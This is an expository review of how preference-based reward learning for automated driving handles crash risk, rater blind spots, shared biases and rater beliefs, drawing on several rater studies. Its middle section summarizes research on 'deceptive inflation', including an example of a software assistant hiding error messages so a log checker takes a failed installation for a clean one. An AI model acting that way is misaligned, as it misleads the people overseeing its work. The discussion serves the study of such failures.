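Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, and a model based on regret predicted their choices better than one based on return. But every move on that grid had a certain result, so the workers never had to judge a risky choice that turned out well. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added chance to the same kind of task through tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?", with 10 people in each. The second wording moved answers slightly towards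 regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. A third wording, meant to steer people towards the change in expected return, significantly moved them towards regret instead. The groups were too small to settle whether asking about the decision makes raters weigh what might have happened. These people also knew the rules of the tunnels, whereas raters of driving clips aren't told how often children run out from behind vans.

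### How bad is a crash, in seconds?

Raters would not have to estimate probabilities if accident records or a simulator supplied the chance that a child steps into the road. Their comparisons would only have to reveal how bad a collision is compared with a few seconds' delay, and the planner could combine the two.

The order in which people rank outcomes does not determine how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small example. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a fixed amount. The risky action is better on average if the win is 11, and the safe action is better if the win is 9. But a rater who compares outcomes without error ranks them the same way in both cases, with the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. Even with unlimited comparisons, the program could not tell which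 action is right. Similarly, everyone prefers a quick merge to a slow one and a slow one to a crash, but this ranking does not show how much crash risk a person would accept for a quicker merge.

Raters' mistakes help measure the difference in reward between two clips, because raters choose the worse clip less often as the difference grows. When the difference is large, mistakes become too rare to count. If one point of reward equals one second of delay and b, the rater's consistency, is 1, a rater would choose a clip that is 10 points worse about once in 22,000 comparisons. If all 40,560 answers in *The Reasonable Crowd* had compared a crash with a slow but safe drive, and every one had gone against the crash, they would show that a crash is worse than about 10 seconds of delay. They could not show whether it is as bad as 20 seconds of delay or a million. Comparisons using outcomes of intermediate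 severity could help, but reaching a million seconds in steps of 10 would take 100,000 steps.

Raters could also compare chances instead of single outcomes. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, do this for a robot that moves among pedestrians. They simulate 50 possible outcomes for each action, and the comparison is between the two whole sets. This is the right kind of comparison for collision risk, but 50 simulations will usually miss a rare collision. An action with a 1% chance of collision produces at least one collision in only about 40% of such sets, and the merge that crashes once in 10,000 times does so in about 0.5%.

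Experiments in behavioural economics have found that people give small chances too much weight. Tung and colleagues simulated raters who do this, using a formula that in one setting treats a 1% chance as if it were about 8%. They trained two programs on the answers. The program that assumed undistorted chances learned a worse reward function than the one that also estimated the distortion. When the simulated raters did not distort chances, the simpler program did better. No people took part, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The experiment shows that a program can confuse how much raters dislike collisions with how likely they feel collisions to be, even when the raters are shown the chances.

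*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) argues that nobody needs to ask about chances directly, because a long enough trajectory contains each kind of event in its true proportion. This holds in principle, but for the style with 4 crashes per million miles, a clip at 30 mph would have to run for about 8,300 hours to contain one crash on average.

### Danger outside the picture

A rater can also miss events that happened off camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a program learns from such raters. In its example, a software assistant can suppress error messages, so the person who checks its log mistakes a failed installation for a clean one. The paper models a rater who forms a belief about what probably happened from what is visible, then compares clips by their expected return under that belief. The learning algorithm treats these comparisons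 as if the rater had seen everything. The resulting planner drives in whatever way looks best to the rater.

Suppose the clips come from a forward-facing camera, which cannot show a lorry braking behind the car. Merging ahead of the lorry scores 2 points, making its driver brake hard subtracts 4, and waiting scores 0. A rater who sees a neat merge and thinks there is a 20% chance that the lorry braked hard values the clip at 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and so prefers it to waiting. If the planner's merges actually force hard braking 80% of the time, their average score is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, but training on the rater's answers will still teach the planner to merge ahead.

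Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The planner's driving looks better than the best driving would, and raters overestimate it by more than they would the best driving. The definition does not require the planner to intend this. They prove that if training settles on driving that looks best but isn't, and the best driving does not look best, the result must show deceptive inflation or a second fault, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same picture.

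Overjustification means giving up something of value so that raters stop underestimating the driving. Suppose a planner always leaves the lorry plenty of room, so each merge is worth the full 2 points. A suspicious rater who puts the chance of hard braking at 70% values each merge at −0.8 and prefers to see the car wait. The planner learns to wait, losing 2 points, because raters can see from the clip that waiting is safe. A restricted view can thus produce reckless or needlessly timid driving, depending on whether raters assume that what they cannot see is safe.

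Lang and colleagues also note that the problem disappears for a rater who knows exactly how the planner drives and how the world responds, and who reasons perfectly from both. In the merge example, this rater would know that the lorry brakes hard 80% of the time and would value the clip correctly on average. But they could also state the planner's collision risk without watching a clip, so they would learn nothing from the comparison.

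A more practical fix is to give the program the rater's beliefs, which corrects some errors but not others. Suppose the rater always assumes a 20% chance of hidden braking. Given that belief, the program can work out from the rater's answers that the merge is worth 1.2 points on average. A reward of 2 for a merge without hard braking and −2 for a merge with it gives that average, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. So does a reward of 1 without braking and 2 with it, which would teach the planner to force lorries to brake. Both rewards fit every answer the rater could give about this view, so collecting more answers would not separate them. Lang and colleagues prove in general how much the answers leave undetermined. In some cases they leave nothing undetermined, and in this case clips from a rear camera would settle which reward is right. In four small tests with a simulated rater, a program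 that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three, and the ordinary method found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people hold beliefs about whole sequences of events. In their model, the rater has a belief about each feature, such as how close the lorry was. This fits the misread gap in the previous section, where a clearance of 0.2 looked like 0.9. If the program used 0.9 in its update, its probabilities for the three sets of weights would become 0.38, 0.34 and 0.29 instead of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16, so the misreading would mislead it much less. But someone would first have to find out that this rater reads 0.2 as 0.9.

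Lang and Forré's theory also shows that learning every weight requires the raters' beliefs, taken across all the clips, to vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Raters who assume in every clip that the space behind a van is empty don't meet this condition, so no number of their answers can reveal how much they would mind a child being there. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained AI models might help describe what raters believe, but they have not tested the idea.

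*RLHS* (2025) extends the warning from things raters cannot see to things they cannot predict, and proposes simulated hindsight to reduce the problem. The parked van is an example of both, because even a rater who could see the whole street would have to guess whether a child was about to run.

### Errors that a vote removes and errors it keeps

A majority vote cancels errors particular to one rater, such as a glance away or a wrong key press, but not a bias that raters share. The clip itself can also cause a shared error, as when a low camera makes every gap look longer to all raters.

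If raters' errors are independent, each rater is still slightly better than chance on a hard pair, say 55% likely to pick the safer clip. An illusion that affects all the raters can lower that figure to just below chance, say 45%. This difference is hard to notice in individual raters, but a majority vote magnifies it, because adding raters makes the vote more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second.

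| Number of independent raters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* states that choices convey preferences only if they reflect those preferences more often than not. The same holds for judgements of risk, and a shared illusion violates this condition on the pairs it affects. If it affects 30% of the pairs, 25 raters choose the safer clip in about 58% of all pairs, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 70%. The affected pairs are probably not a random 30%, because overestimating a gap matters most when the gap is short.

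Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, find a similar split in the error of a learned reward function. One part shrinks as more comparisons are collected, while another, caused by a faulty model of the hidden situation, stays the same. The faulty model in their study belongs to the learning program rather than the raters, but if raters all misread gaps in the same way, more comparisons won't remove that error either.

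Two raters who are each right 55% of the time give the same answer 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and so do two raters who are each right 45% of the time.

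## Comparisons in which one clip contains a crash

Rejecting a clip that shows a crash is the easiest task for raters, because they don't have to imagine a hidden child or guess how often a lorry driver looks away. If they fail at this, we are unlikely to learn much from their choices about less visible danger.

Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues ran a small version of this test in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026). They took scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of sensor recordings from city driving, and used a perception program to turn each one into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map. They then drew two possible paths for an automated car on each map.

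A script then ranked the paths, subtracting points for every step at which the car overlapped another road user or a walkway. If the scores were tied, the path that ended nearer the target won, and if those distances were also equal, the shorter path won. Separately, 21 people learned what the map symbols meant, watched the two paths as short videos side by side, and picked the one they preferred.

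| Scene | Difference between the two paths | Votes for the script's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hits a car | 21 of 21 |
| 2 | One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| 3 | One takes a longer route to the target | 19 of 21 |
| 4 | One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| 5 | Both stop short, one farther away | 15 of 21 |
| 6 | One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| 7 | One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

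The script matched 124 of the 146 votes (84.9%). This figure mostly measures how much the raters agreed with each other, because the script picked the more popular path in all seven scenes. No other rule that gives one answer per scene could have scored higher.

The 84.9% agreement also does not show that people put safety first. Agreement was the same when Pohl and colleagues ranked the paths by distance to the target before safety, because the safer path never ended farther from the target. Raters who would accept some danger to arrive sooner therefore had almost no chance to show it. Scene 6 came closest to a conflict between safety and progress. The path that avoided the pedestrian was about a quarter longer, and 20 of 21 people still chose it. Pohl and colleagues want future scenes to make people choose between safety and progress.

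### The cyclist that seven people hit

Seven of the 20 people who answered the cyclist question chose the clip with the collision. Pohl and colleagues doubt that these people knowingly accepted the collision, since the same group almost unanimously rejected the other two crashes. They suspect the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture.

If that is right, more than seven people probably missed the collision. Suppose everyone who saw it rejected that clip, and everyone who missed it picked at random. Half of those who missed it would then choose the safe clip by luck. The seven who didn't choose the safe clip would be the other half, so about 14 of the 20 would have missed the collision. By the same reasoning, about two of 21 would have missed the pedestrian.

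The explanation is plausible, but Pohl and colleagues did not ask participants what they had seen, and small size alone cannot account for the result. From above, a pedestrian takes up less room than a cyclist, yet nearly everybody avoided the pedestrian. The collision with the cyclist does not seem to have been briefer either. The script subtracts a fixed amount for each step of overlap, and it gave the path through the cyclist −120 points and the path through the pedestrian −100, although a walkway penalty may have contributed to either score. Nobody can have picked the cyclist clip for a shorter route, because its route was longer. The cyclist's colour or position may have made the cyclist hard to see. Viewers may also have assumed that the cyclist would ride out of the way before the car arrived.

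The clips could not settle that last point, because only the automated car moves in them. The researchers froze everyone else on purpose, to find out how much people and scripts can judge from the layout of a scene. The car itself moves from square to square on a grid, without realistic steering, speed or braking. Viewers could see whether the car's outline crossed somebody else's, but not whether a gap was closing or whether the car could have stopped. A collision at walking pace and one at 50 kilometres an hour would look the same.

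The sample is also small. Seven of 20 votes is compatible with a true share between about 18% and 57%, which includes the 50% expected from chance. Even the unanimous vote against hitting the car is compatible with up to 13% of people choosing it. Each kind of road user was the victim in only one scene, so these votes can't show whether people overlook cyclists in general or only overlooked this one.

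Suppose a learning program fits the standard preference model to these votes with b = 1 and treats the collision as the only difference between the two clips. The difference in reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of votes, which is ln(20/1) = 3.0 for the pedestrian and ln(13/7) = 0.6 for the cyclist. The program would score hitting a pedestrian as about five times as bad as hitting a cyclist, although the votes may differ because of how the clips show the collisions.

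Crashes that raters miss also limit the penalty a program can learn. If half the raters miss a crash and guess, at most 75% of the votes go against the clip that contains it, so the difference in reward between the two clips cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, whether the crash scraped a bumper or killed someone.

### The votes behind *The Reasonable Crowd*

Five years earlier, researchers at the automated-driving company Motional asked a similar question on a much larger scale. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, they created 92 traffic scenes and 576 drives through them in a three-dimensional simulator. They built some scenes by hand and selected others from the output of a traffic simulator.

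The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 97%, and more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, as reported on a questionnaire. They also had to pass a test made up of easy pairs. Together, the 65 who took part gave about 24 answers on each of the 1,682 pairs.

Agreement among raters varied widely across pairs. On 763 pairs (45%), more than 90% of raters chose the same clip, while on 180 pairs (11%), the split was 60 to 40 or closer. The researchers deliberately included pairs of varying difficulty, which accounts for much of this disagreement.

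About 14% of the pairs, or roughly 235, contain collisions. *The Reasonable Crowd* does not report agreement for these pairs separately, so its published results do not show how often raters picked a crash over a safe drive. The votes are public, so a researcher could count them.

The count would need care because the clips were rendered in an old version of the company's simulator and did not show every collision clearly, which the researchers say lowered the quality of the answers. Raters also find it hard to judge speed in a simulation, and speed largely determines how bad a crash is. Hitting someone at 50 kilometres an hour involves 25 times the energy of hitting them at 10.

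The other road users in these clips follow fixed paths and do not react to the automated car. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a human driver would have slowed down. Braking then seems to have caused the crash, so raters' votes against the clip count against braking. Raters give a single answer when they choose between two clips, which combines their judgments of fault and outcome. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), which introduced the ranked lists of driving rules that Motional used, offers a partial remedy by describing two collision rules, one for crashes that are the automated car's fault and a lower-ranked one for crashes that someone else causes.

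### A hand-written ordering and models fitted to the votes

The Motional researchers wanted to know how well a formula could reproduce the crowd's choices. They wrote 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians and staying in the lane and below the speed limit. Each rule gives a drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

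Experts then ranked the rules without seeing any votes. They put collisions with pedestrians first, followed by collisions with vehicles and leaving the drivable area, and put lane keeping near the bottom. The comparison uses the most important rule that each drive breaks. The drive whose most important broken rule ranks lower wins, and if both drives have the same one, the drive with the smaller violation wins. So any drive with a collision loses to any drive without one. The ordering left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because the experts had not said whether crowding a vehicle on the left is worse than crowding one on the right. For those pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the votes.

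They also fitted several models to the votes alone. Each model takes the differences between two drives' 14 scores and predicts which drive the crowd found more reasonable. The correct answer for each pair came from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive a score based on all its votes. They tested each model on scenes that were not in its training data.

| Share of raters who chose the more popular clip | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Ordering plus decision tree |
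|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

A typical rater agreed with the crowd's answer 84.1% of the time, and the random forest, which averages many decision trees, came close to that rate.

In the last band, nearly all raters disagreed with the ordering on about 100 pairs. *The Reasonable Crowd* does not report how many of these pairs contain a crash. When only one drive in a pair has a crash, the ordering always ranks the crash-free drive higher, so raters who disagreed either preferred the drive with the crash or did not see the crash.

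In 2026, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested a new ordering on the same votes in *ScenicRules*. They sorted their rules into groups and ranked the groups without using the votes. This ranking matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, and adjusting thresholds, such as how much clearance a pedestrian needs, raised that to 81.8%. Choosing a separate ranking for each scene to fit the votes gave 86.0%, which is therefore an upper limit. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences between people.

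The ordering's verdict also changed on 69 pairs when Chang and colleagues reworded a rule to require only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road.

None of these accuracy figures is very informative about crashes. Each pair accounts for only 0.06 percentage points, so a model can choose very badly between two collisions with no visible effect on its score.

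### Why two models preferred to hit a pedestrian

*The Reasonable Crowd* describes a pair of clips in which the automated car hits a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 raters, 29 preferred the clip with the vehicle collision, and the hand-written ordering ranks the clips the same way. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked the pedestrian collision as the better drive.

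Raters may have contributed to this error through their votes on other pairs, but not through their votes on this one, where 85% gave the answer most people would expect. The violation scores come from the simulator's records, which include collisions that the video did not show clearly. Whenever raters overlooked such a collision, their votes pushed the models toward giving collisions less weight.

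The models had separate scores for hitting pedestrians and for hitting vehicles, but the scale of these scores may have caused trouble. Both grow with the severity of the impact, and a car crash involves much more energy than a collision with a person. *The Reasonable Crowd* does not give its formula, but Chang and colleagues use kinetic energy. Under their formulas, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 36 kilometres an hour scores about 10 kilojoules, if the two move on together. The same car hitting a stationary car of equal weight scores about 38 kilojoules. A logistic regression multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. On scores like these, it would rank the pedestrian collision as worse only if its weight on pedestrian collisions were at least 3.6 times its weight on vehicle collisions.

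Scale cannot fully explain this mistake, however, because the random forest also made it. Its trees compare each score difference with a threshold, so changing a score's units does not affect them.

The remaining issue is how much either model could learn from the votes. When one clip shows a pedestrian collision and the other has no crash, the logistic regression can predict the votes with almost any positive weight on pedestrian collisions. The same is true of the weight on vehicle collisions when a clip with a vehicle collision is paired with a safe drive. Neither kind of pair fixes the ratio between the two weights. Only pairs that compare one crash with another do so directly, and such pairs may be scarce in these data because collisions were among the rarer violations.

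Some choices in the method made the problem worse. The researchers reduced each pair to a single correct answer, so a vote of 29 to 5 counted no more than a vote of 18 to 16. Training penalized a wrong answer about a pedestrian's life no more than a wrong answer about lane position. A car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to one, and *The Reasonable Crowd* notes that those two scores are correlated. A model can therefore attribute votes against such clips to the lack of clearance and give the collision itself little weight.

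The evidence suggests that the error comes mostly from the fitting and from a shortage of the right pairs, though unclear renderings may have contributed. Anyone could test this on the public votes by retraining the models with extra weight on collision pairs, or with a yes-or-no feature for hitting a person. If the error remained after both changes, there would be reason to doubt the votes on other pairs. The researchers mention extra weight as an option, but point out that 14% of the pairs already contain collisions. They consider how best to build expert judgement into fitted models an open question.

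*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* avoids the problem by keeping the collision rules permanently at the top of the ordering and letting a program learn only the rules below them. Even deliberately misleading data then could not make the planner accept a crash to follow local driving habits. Chang and colleagues also fixed the group of safety-critical rules in first place when they fitted a ranking to each scene. The designers therefore decide how bad a crash is, and raters' votes on crash clips don't affect that.

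### What the view does to a vote

Pohl's raters looked straight down on a map, and the Motional raters watched a three-dimensional rendering. The choice of camera can make a gap easier or harder to judge. In an overhead image 1,000 pixels wide that shows 100 metres of road, two people standing 20 and 25 metres ahead of the car are 50 pixels apart. In an image of the same width from a camera behind the windscreen, 1.4 metres above the road with a 60-degree field of view, the feet of the same two people are only about 12 pixels apart vertically, so a near miss and a light contact can look much alike.

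The overhead view also removes a cue that drivers use to judge how soon an object will reach them. In a driver's view, an object on a collision course appears to grow faster and faster as it gets close, but from above it stays the same size. The overhead view can show people whom no driver could have seen, so a rater may blame the car for hitting someone who was behind a van until the last moment.

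Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, drew a planner's path and a human driver's path onto camera images from 151 difficult scenes and asked five annotators whether the planner's path added any threat. The annotators could replay the second before the decision, but they had to imagine the drive itself from the lines. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they gave matching answers in 79% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

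The two outsiders were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that the outsiders had difficulty picturing a car's motion from a line on an image, which made it harder for them to anticipate trouble. Two of the three researchers had also given noisier answers at first, but improved once the instructions included more examples. The outsiders did not get the same training, so Sun and colleagues do not conclude that lay people can't do the task.

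Some annotators overlooked visible details. In one scene, the planned path drifted towards a row of traffic cones, and in another it drifted onto a double yellow line. Some people judged these deviations too small to matter or missed them because they had not used the magnifier carefully. In other scenes, annotators disagreed about whether the road was one-way, which determines whether drifting left is harmless or leads into oncoming traffic. Half of the labels took less than five seconds, which left little time to check such details.

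The annotators for *WorldLens* (2025), who judged the realism and physical plausibility of computer-generated driving videos, took far longer, averaging a little over two minutes per annotation. They saw each video next to three synchronised versions that showed each object's type, its distance, and a box around it. Such displays might have made Pohl's cyclist obvious, but *WorldLens* gave everyone all four views, so its annotation process does not measure how much the extra three helped. When the two groups of annotators disagreed, they judged the video again, which makes the final scores more consistent but does not ensure that they are correct.

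*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) describes a study in which viewers watched driving clips with one region kept sharp, to imitate where a driver looks, and rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel in that car. Ratings were generally higher when the sharp region followed a computer model's prediction than when it followed a real driver's gaze. The result shows that a visual effect can change how safe people feel, but because the question was about the driver's attention, it does not show that blur changes how people judge the driving itself.

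*Imperceptible relaxation of collision avoidance constraints in virtual crowds* starts from the idea that a computer graphics program can save computing time by letting distant figures collide when viewers won't notice. It tests how well people detect collisions between walking figures as the camera angle, distance, depth of overlap and crowd density change. The same factors vary between driving clips.

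In *Perception of Collisions between Virtual Characters*, Stüvel, Egges and van der Stappen used a design that would suit driving clips well. They asked people to classify 32 videos, 16 of which contained a collision, as colliding or not colliding. The videos varied in the angle between the characters and in how severe the collision was or how narrowly it was avoided. Without the videos of misses, a person who answered "collision" every time would get a perfect score.

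Researchers who study remote driving also vary the viewpoint. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field test in which people steered full-size vehicles using a bird's-eye view, cites earlier simulator work on how the camera's position affects safety and workload. But people who are steering a car may notice different things from people who are comparing two clips.

None of these experiments showed the same crash to some raters from above and to others from the driver's seat. A simulator could do this easily because it can render one drive from any position. About 27 raters per view would usually be enough to distinguish a 35% acceptance rate, as with the cyclist, from a 5% rate. Half of the clips should end in contact and half in a near miss. After choosing the better clip, each rater should also say whether the car touched anyone, to separate those who saw the collision and accepted it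 from those who missed it.

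## Comparisons in which neither clip crashes

When both clips end safely, raters can't reject either one for crashing, so they choose between a quicker and a slower drive, or a smoother and a rougher one.

Dandekar and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether raters' opinion of the car affects such choices. In each pair of clips, both cars obeyed the law and followed the same route for the same length of time. One car drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a small mistake, while the other drove more slowly and had more room for error. In one pair, the faster car overtook a slow vehicle and reached the far end of a bridge, while the cautious car stayed behind it and had barely got onto the bridge when the clip ended.

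One group of participants first watched a video of a car that obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and successfully overtook. Another group watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. For each pair, they gave a preference on a graded scale, a confidence rating and a reason.

All three groups judged clips from the same pool, so raters who considered only what happened in the clips would have answered the same way whichever video they saw first. But the answers differed between groups (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crashing car leaned further towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the competent one (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would lean further towards the cautious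 clips about two times in three, ignoring ties.

Neither the group that saw the crash video (p = 0.229) nor the group that saw the competent car (p = 0.847) differed significantly from the control group. The control group's answers were closer to the second group's, which may mean people trust a simulated car to drive well until they see it fail.

The result is evidence that something outside the clip influences raters' judgments, though it may not be an estimate of crash probability. The crash video could have made people uneasy or led them to guess that the researchers wanted caution. Dandekar and colleagues also told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, to make them think about how a learning car might behave. Raters who only have to pick the better clip may think about this less.

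It is also unclear from the experiment whether raters favor assertive driving overall, because Dandekar and colleagues do not report how often people preferred the faster clip.

### Which answers counted

Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers dropped eight of those at random to make the groups equal. To pass, a participant had to strongly prefer a car driving normally to one that hit a guardrail and to another that ran a red light, and had to be extremely confident both times. The checks probably removed many people who were not watching. They also removed anyone who noticed the guardrail crash but was only fairly sure of the answer, and anyone who missed it, as some people may have missed the cyclist in the previous section. The result therefore applies to attentive people with firm opinions.

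Dandekar and colleagues then kept only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. In their experience, low confidence on online platforms often means someone hurried or lost interest. The worry is reasonable, but the filter can produce a difference between groups by itself, because the video may change how confident people feel.

Suppose that half of all answers in each group favour the cautious clip, and that a filter then keeps only the answers people are extremely confident in. The group that saw the competent car is equally confident in both kinds of answer, so half of its remaining answers still favour caution. The group that saw the crashes is extremely confident in 60% of its cautious answers but only 30% of its answers for the faster clip, so two thirds of its remaining answers favour caution, although nobody has changed which clip they prefer.

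The researchers defend their analysis as conservative because they used a strict correction for multiple tests. That correction does not address this kind of selection, but analyzing all the answers from the same 138 people would. The discarded answers also matter for collision risk, because a thoughtful rater is most likely to hesitate when the time saved and the added danger nearly balance.

### Judging a clip by the driver one imagines

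Dandekar and colleagues explain the effect of the videos with a belief-based preference model. It changes the regret model in one respect, by replacing the perfect driver with the driver that the rater imagines. The score of a clip is then

G = sum over the clip of [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Q and V are the same expected totals as in the regret model, except that the car now drives as the rater expects it to, not as well as possible. The standard preference model turns the scores of two clips into a probability. (The full formula also gives later moments slightly less weight.)

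Suppose overtaking on the bridge saves 5 seconds, each second saved is worth 1 point, and a crash loses a million points. When b = 1, a rater who thinks this car would crash once in a million such manoeuvres picks overtaking 98% of the time, and one who thinks it would crash once in 100,000 picks it less than 1% of the time. As in the example of the child behind the parked van, the raters disagree only about a probability, but here the probability depends on how well the car drives, and raters can't learn that from either clip.

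Raters should therefore hold accurate beliefs about what the planner will be able to do after training. Assuming perfect driving is right only in a special case, with unlimited error-free answers and a planner that can learn any behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief:

loss in expected reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

Here δ is the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation, compared with the ideal belief. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. If the ideal belief puts the crash rate at one in 100,000 and the rater puts it at one in a million, the expected penalty is 10 points under the ideal belief and 1 point under the rater's, so δ is 9 points. With γ = 0.99, the planner can lose at most 900 points.

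The bound holds because a large enough error changes the planner's choice in that one situation, and each changed choice loses at most δ. The total weight of all the moments at which the planner could face the situation is 1/(1 − γ). This is the worst case, in which the planner is always in that situation. A tighter version multiplies the loss by the share of time the planner spends there, so if overtaking takes up 1% of that time, the limit falls from 900 points to 9. Errors about rare situations therefore lower the planner's score only slightly, unless the error is very large, as it can be when the penalty for a crash is a million points.

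The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free answers, and a planner that stores a separate choice for every situation and follows every answer. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to noisy answers but not to neural networks, in which a mistaken answer about one junction can change behaviour at others. The bound therefore does not apply directly to a real planner.

### The walk beside the cliff

To test a less idealized learner, the researchers built a small world of 7 by 7 squares. The agent starts in a corner, and a goal worth 200 points lies further along the same edge. Two cliff squares between them each deduct 200 points. With some probability, the agent moves at random instead of following its plan.

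A simulated rater, assuming a certain amount of clumsiness, compared pieces of 100 random walks, and the agent learned from its answers. The table shows the average reward the agent then earned.

| Clumsiness the rater assumed | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
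| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A rater who assumes the agent is perfect approves of the short route next to the cliff. If the agent is actually clumsy, it learns to walk there and often falls off. At a clumsiness of 0.5, this agent scored 1.1 points lower than an agent whose rater judged its clumsiness correctly.

Trust did less harm in the table's other columns. At a clumsiness of 0.3, the agent lost only 0.4 points with the trusting rater, and at 0.1 it did better with that rater than with one whose belief was exactly right. The largest losses came from excessive caution. An agent that never slipped earned 7.92 points with a trusting rater and 1.71 with one who assumed a clumsiness of 0.3. Trust would do more harm if the penalty for the cliff were larger relative to the reward for the goal, as it would be when weighing a fatal crash against a few seconds saved. No people took part,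 so the table shows what effect these beliefs would have, but it doesn't show which beliefs raters hold.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a planner's known weaknesses, or showing them its current driving before each round of comparisons. They stress that the clips must be representative, because choosing flattering ones would manipulate the answers. Raters can learn about recurring faults, such as late braking, from representative clips, but they cannot learn the crash rate. A handful of such clips will almost never include a crash, so nearly every rater would trust the planner more after watching them.

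### Pairs with the same safety score

Another way to test whether people prefer assertive driving is to have them compare paths that a computer rates as equally safe. Song and colleagues came close to this with the *DriveCritic* test set, although they built it to find pairs that a rule-based score gets wrong. The score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, and multiplies four items (at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction of travel and traffic lights) by a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

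Song and colleagues first applied the score to the trained drivers who had made the recordings. On the test scenes, these drivers averaged 1.00 for both collisions and time to collision, but 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping. A driver loses the lane-keeping point by staying more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, even when passing a stopped vehicle. Progress is measured against the distance covered by a reference planner that ignores much of the context, so a driver also loses points for slowing down with good reason.

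The researchers then paired each recorded path with an artificial one from a large library. In 663 test pairs, one path left its lane and went further while the other stayed in lane. In the other 503, the artificial path went further than the driver's, scoring at least 0.2 higher on progress, and both paths had perfect scores on every other measure.

The paper's one annotator favoured the driver's slower path in about 60% of the progress pairs and penalised the driver's caution in the other 199. Song and colleagues interpret this split as real ambiguity, since holding back is sometimes courteous or prudent and sometimes needless. A rater who simply preferred speed would have chosen the faster path nearly every time.

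In these pairs, however, the slower path was always the human one, so a preference for caution and a preference for human driving would lead to the same choice. In the lane pairs, the human driver sometimes left the lane to keep moving and sometimes stayed in lane and made less progress. The annotator picked the human path in 608 of the 663 pairs (91.7%), which suggests that human driving mattered more than caution.

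Always choosing the human path would match 78.2% of the labels in the whole test set. The AI judge that Song and colleagues trained matched 76.0%, although it wasn't told which path was human. The annotator may still have considered risk. The recorded driver could see the whole street and may have slowed for something the score does not measure. But the annotator may also have recognised the natural shape of a human path without thinking about why the driver took it.

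The rule-based score agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of the test pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. In the progress pairs the rule must always favour the faster path, since everything else is equal, so it agreed with the annotator on 39.6% of them. The overall figure implies about 43% for the lane pairs. Song and colleagues looked for situations in which the rule seemed to go wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often it disagrees with people about ordinary driving.

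Song and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators, and they acknowledge that a single annotator may have biased the labels. Discarding ambiguous pairs also removed the cases where extra speed was hardest to weigh against extra danger.

Two paths with perfect safety marks can still differ in collision risk. A path that barely meets the time-to-collision limit gets the same mark as one that clears it by several seconds. The score covers only four seconds, and the other vehicles replay their recorded movements without reacting. The faster path in a pair may therefore be more dangerous, and an annotator who rejects it may be seeing a risk that the score doesn't measure.

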